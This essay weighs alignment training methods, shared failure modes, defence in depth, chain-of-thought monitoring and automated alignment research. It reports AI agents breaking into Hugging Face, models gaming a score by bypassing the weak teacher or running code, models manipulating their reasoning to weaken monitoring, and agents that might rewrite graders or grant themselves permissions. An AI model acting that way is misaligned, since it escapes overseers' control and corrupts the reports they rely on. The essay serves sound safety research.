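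Rewording a rule can make its interpretation more consistent. He et al. had one model read each of five rules in 12 ways borrowed from legal interpretation, and measured disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" reduced the average disagreement from 0.41 to 0.03. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected changes saw no substantial shift in meaning.

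Developers should still be cautious about one of those changes, which replaced a requirement that every response "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery with a rule that only forbids promoting or condoning them. The readings probably agree more because almost any ordinary answer, such as a soup recipe, satisfies the new rule. Agreement between readings is itself a proxy, and improving it can weaken what the rule was meant to require.

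## Choosing methods and research priorities

A developer choosing a training method needs to know which objections count against one method more than another. In the table below, "specific" means the problem comes from a part that only one method has, and "shared" means other methods also have the problem, at least to some degree. "Reduced" means the method has a milder form of the problem, and a dash means the problem does not arise.

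| Objection | Human feedback | Recursive reward modelling | Debate | Constitutional scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge has too little time to check long work | Shared | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| The judge lacks the skill to check difficult work | Shared | Reduced | Reduced | Shared |
| Training exploits errors in the score | Shared | Shared | Reduced | Shared |
| Human judging is expensive | Shared | Shared | Shared | Reduced |
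| The judge or helper has the policy's blind spots | Reduced | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Early steps can earn reward by rigging later ones | Reduced | Shared | Shared | Reduced |
| Splitting up the work hides a flaw | – | Shared | Shared | – |
| Correct scores leave motives open | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Somebody has to decide whose values count | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
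| Errors build up along a chain of helpers | – | Specific | – | – |
| One side of the contest has the easier job | – | – | Specific | – |
| Repeated principles set priorities that nobody chose | – | – | – | Specific |

Some of these entries depend on conditions or limited evidence. Human feedback and constitutional scoring mostly avoid rigged early steps, but only while each reply ends the task. The evidence that debate does better against exploited errors comes mainly from one experiment with mathematics problems. The human feedback column has no "specific" entry, even though that method has drawn the most criticism.

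An objection that applies to every method helps a developer choose between them only if it affects some more than others. If every method had a 5% chance of producing a model with a hidden aim, a developer would have good reason to worry, but no reason to prefer debate to human feedback. Small trials may not reveal differences between methods. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared fine-tuning objectives on the same harmless data. The choice of objective had little effect on safety in small training runs, but in larger ones it strongly affected how well models resisted attacks and how stable their character was.

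An objection specific to one method counts against that method, but the developer still has to weigh it against what the method improves. For example, a debate in which one side has the easier job may still give better verdicts than a judge working alone.

Neither kind of objection shows that an untried alternative is better. Researchers know of so many problems with human feedback partly because developers have used it so widely, while the problems of a method that nobody has used at scale have had little chance to appear.

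### Which techniques fail together

Dung and Mai, a philosopher and a machine-learning researcher, asked a related question in 2025: which safety techniques would fail under the same conditions? They examined human feedback, AI feedback of the constitutional kind, debate, and four others:

- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will outperform its teacher.
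- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions, with stated uncertainty, but does not pursue goals.

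They then judged whether each technique was prone to each of seven failures. The first is a high "safety tax" (a cost or loss of performance that developers may refuse to accept). The others are very high or suddenly increasing capability, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AIs, emergent misalignment, tasks that are about as hard to evaluate as to perform, and dangerous generalisation from alignment training. In this version of their matrix, "yes" means the technique is prone to the failure.

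| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
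| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Dangerous generalisation is the most widely shared failure, affecting every technique except Scientist AI. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to nearly the same failures, which Dung and Mai attribute to all three using pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share the fewest failures with those three, but both are expensive. Debate and representation engineering complement each other, since for almost every failure, at least one of them is unaffected.

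Dung and Mai draw three recommendations from this. Publicly funded projects could pursue Scientist AI, because they face less commercial pressure than private laboratories. Laboratories could study how to fit debate into ordinary training, with representation engineering as a further layer. The field should also study how alignment training generalises.

The matrix rests heavily on judgement, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory and uncertain. A "yes" or "no" doesn't show how likely a failure is or how much harm it would do. The matrix is also inconsistent with their text in places. In the text, they warn that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the matrix marks it as free of both. Changing those entries would raise the technique's failures from two to four. They also count capability jumps as a failure of Scientist AI in the text, but the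 matrix marks this "unclear".

The case for combining debate with representation engineering depends heavily on whether debate is vulnerable to early deception. Dung and Mai answer "no" because theorems show that honest strategies can win. Those theorems assume good play, which exploration hacking could prevent. If the answer became "yes", the two methods would share two serious failures, early deception and dangerous generalisation. A developer who used both would also have to pay for both, even though one is cheap.

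Recursive reward modelling is missing from the matrix. Iterated amplification is the most similar method there, but recursive reward modelling depends directly on evaluation being easier than doing, so it would probably have a "yes" in that column.

The finding that methods built on the same training process share most of their failures would still hold under all these changes. It also agrees with the substitution test, which showed that changing the method would remove few objections. Dung told Foom, a science journalism site, that there had been little systematic thinking about what it means to protect AI systems with several independent safeguards.

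### The arithmetic of shared failure

Combining safeguards in this way is called *defence in depth*. If one fails, another may still work. Casper and colleagues recommend it for systems trained on human feedback, but warn that safeguards with unrelated failures may be hard to find.

Suppose that each of *n* methods fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that a shared cause with probability *c* makes them all fail at once. The chance that every method fails is

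$$P=c+(1-c)\,p^{\,n}$$

The table uses a 10% failure rate for each method and a shared cause with a probability of 5%.

| Number of methods | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

The second method is very useful even with the shared cause, but the fourth adds almost nothing. Halving the probability of the shared cause would lower the three-method figure to about 2.6%.

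A less reliable method can be a better addition if the shared cause does not affect it. Suppose the developer replaces the third method with one that fails 30% of the time but is unaffected by the shared cause. The chance that all the methods fail drops from 5.1% to about 1.8%. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that research should often favour techniques that fail in unusual ways over more reliable ones that fail in the usual ways.

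This calculation assumes that one working method is enough to prevent harm, which is often untrue of training methods. When a developer trains one policy on both human ratings and debate verdicts, a bad signal can outweigh a good one, as the clicks did in OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy update. The calculation fits better when the extra safeguard is separate from training, as with a monitor that can stop an action or a test that can block a release.

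### What to work on next

Researchers can agree about which failures are shared across methods and still disagree about priorities. One argument for improving the evaluator is that better judgements help every method. But giving evaluators more assistance does not always improve their judgements. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which people checked facts in AI outputs. AI-generated evidence helped them a lot, but adding details such as the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust the AI too much and lower their accuracy.

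Restricting consequence-based reward removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, even if no judge could detect them. Ought argued in 2022 that this work should start early, because if advanced systems cause trouble, people will probably want to switch to process supervision for the most important uses, but can do so only if the methods are ready. It also expected outcome-based systems to be harder to abandon once established. Ought thought that mostly process-based systems with a little outcome-based optimisation would probably be safe enough.

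Generalisation and models' internals are worth studying because none of the four methods removes these failures. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that generalisation is the fundamental challenge of alignment, because as models become more capable, they face situations less like those in their training. He doubts that researchers will soon have a satisfactory theory of it without help from more powerful AI. For now, he considers being able to test alignment techniques arguably more important than the techniques themselves.

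Some evidence suggests that the reinforcement learning method matters less than other parts of training. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. On tests of misalignment, unsafe answers and reward hacking, these models scored much like the released versions. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. If it holds more widely, developers who want safer models may gain more from improving the examples that models imitate than from changing the source of reward.

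Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 supports the same conclusion. The models' alignment training consisted mostly of human feedback on chats, which had been enough for chatbots, but they misbehaved in tests where they acted as agents. Kutasov and colleagues substantially reduced this misbehaviour by adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing training tasks, even though the tasks did not require the tools. They kept the same kind of training but changed the range of situations it covered. They also found that training on scenarios similar to the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving results on other automated audits, so a developer can easily overestimate the progress made by such training.

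Research on model internals has had mixed results. Shah and Farquhar report that their colleagues mostly abandoned sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features, after largely negative results on practical tasks. Probes, classifiers applied to internal activity, have been more useful and now help Google detect misuse of its models.

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, would restrict where developers use reinforcement learning. He expects good solutions to involve it, but thinks it is most dangerous at a system's top level. A narrow component trained on reward can still be safe to use, but a top-level controller trained that way might use harmless components for harmful ends. For example, a developer could train the chemical plant's summariser on reward but leave people to decide what to do about its summaries. Steiner worries that a capable controller would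 learn how its score is produced and start to manipulate the process, whether the score comes from a person or a program.

The main drawback of this proposal is lower performance, since laboratories now build agents with reinforcement learning on whole tasks. One reader also doubted that such a limit would last, because someone could add reinforcement learning to any safer model.

Shlegeris accepts reward training because he knows of no competitive alternative. He also argues that training on feedback may reach a given level of performance with a less generally capable model than prompting would need. But he prefers research that uses human feedback as a component, for example in recursive oversight or adversarial training, to research that makes it more efficient. Efficiency would matter most if it cut the number of labels a developer needs from millions to thousands, because the developer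 could then get them all from its best experts.

Shlegeris's argument is a good reason to keep using reward, but it doesn't show what to study next. For tasks that people can already judge fairly well, present evidence suggests that additional effort is best spent on generalisation and model internals. For tasks they can't judge, work on the evaluator has to come first, because developers otherwise couldn't tell whether a model had generalised well.

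### Cost and current practice

Developers may reject a method because it is too expensive or limits a system too much, before they consider its safety. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of building only systems as capable as those of 2010. This would avoid catastrophic harm, but hardly any developer would accept it. Human and AI feedback are relatively cheap and make products more useful. Debate requires at least two debaters and a judge. Iterated amplification is expensive because people have to split up the tasks. With MONA, a system loses good strategies that an overseer would not approve in advance.

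Laboratories' public plans mix several approaches. Google DeepMind (2025) described training systems to pursue the right goals through amplified oversight, its term for helping people tell whether an AI's answers are good. By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, most of the team working on this was studying debate. Their wider safety group had shifted towards techniques it could put into production. The group now works directly on current Gemini models, partly because near-future versions may carry out AI research.

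Pachocki describes two main current approaches to alignment training. In the first, an evaluator, usually an AI, rewards the model during reinforcement learning for following a specification, a constitution or learned preferences. This works well on average but can be brittle. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, they refrained from manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training. The second approach builds on good patterns in pretraining data. But enough later training on very hard objectives can teach a model to bend its apparently aligned reasoning to fit the goal.

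OpenAI's main way of checking the results is to monitor the model's reasoning, which it tries not to score in training. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, the company uses this monitoring on its largest reinforcement learning runs. Pachocki reports that the monitoring is becoming less dependable because models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

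Another advertisement, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, describes code review and action monitoring for coding agents, and research on using oversight data and human interventions to train later models. Such training could also teach models to evade the monitor.

Every recent Anthropic system card, the report that accompanies a new model, includes evidence from the model's internals. In October 2026 the company retired its public goal on upholding Claude's constitution in its current form, but it still plans to keep the published text up to date. It had checked samples of its training data and rewards against the constitution and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. The company also aims to keep central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and have AI search them for signs of trouble.

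Public roadmaps and job advertisements are weak evidence of how much money each line of work receives, but they suggest that all three companies now rely on monitoring and testing as well as on a better training signal.

### A chatbot rated reply by reply

For a chatbot that answers one question at a time, human feedback and constitutional scoring are both reasonable, and step approval would add little. The main danger is that raters reward flattery, confident mistakes or unnecessary length.

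A developer can reduce that danger by combining several evaluators and limiting the weight of users' immediate reactions. Someone other than the training judge should test the finished model. If users ask difficult technical questions, an AI critic may be worth adding. Long debates probably are not, because a single critique provided most of the benefit in recent experiments.

This advice would change if the developer began rewarding replies for what users do later, such as returning the next day. The model could then get more reward by making people dependent on it, so approving each reply in advance would become much more useful.

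### A long-running coding agent

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps, and some of them can affect how its later work is scored. It might write its own tests, change the program that grades it, or give itself new permissions. People rating the finished program would miss much of this, and so would a judge that applied a constitution only to the final result.

The developer could keep ordinary outcome rewards for most of the work and use foresight approval for those sensitive steps, which would get no credit from later scores. At two minutes per approval, checking all 200 steps would take nearly seven hours, but checking five would take ten minutes. This mixture is extrapolated from small experiments, and an agent might still find a harmful strategy among the steps that nobody checked. Hidden tests and a separate code reviewer would catch some of those strategies.

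Alignment training also has to include tasks that involve using tools, as experience with Claude 4 showed. The developer should avoid scoring the agent's reasoning where possible, and should limit what the agent can do before a person or monitor can intervene. These limits protect against failures that no choice of reward removes.

### Research that people cannot check

The evidence for debate and recursive reward modelling is weakest for the kind of work they are meant for. This problem is becoming urgent because OpenAI aims to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Pachocki wants to use such a system to work on alignment (Fortune, 2026).

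Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows what can go wrong even when the score is fairly clear. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using labels from a weak one. Their score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model after training}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model at its best}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

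If the weak teacher scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.5 would mean a score of 70%. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Their best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was an early trial of a single idea, so it doesn't show that such research will fail at scale.

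Some copies also gamed the score. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. On a coding task, another ran the code to find the answers. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify these entries because they understood both the task and the hacks. They may not be able to catch such hacks when the output is a new theory of alignment.

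Anthropic suggests that evaluation could become the bottleneck in such research, since models can generate ideas easily. Developers can turn parts of a project into checkable questions, test each result on data the models never saw, and have separate teams repeat important experiments. Debate or trained critics can help with the remaining judgements, and approving each step is attractive when the outcome won't be known for years. If no evaluator passes these checks, developers can still use a model to suggest ideas and run experiments, but they should not train it on how convincing its conclusions look.
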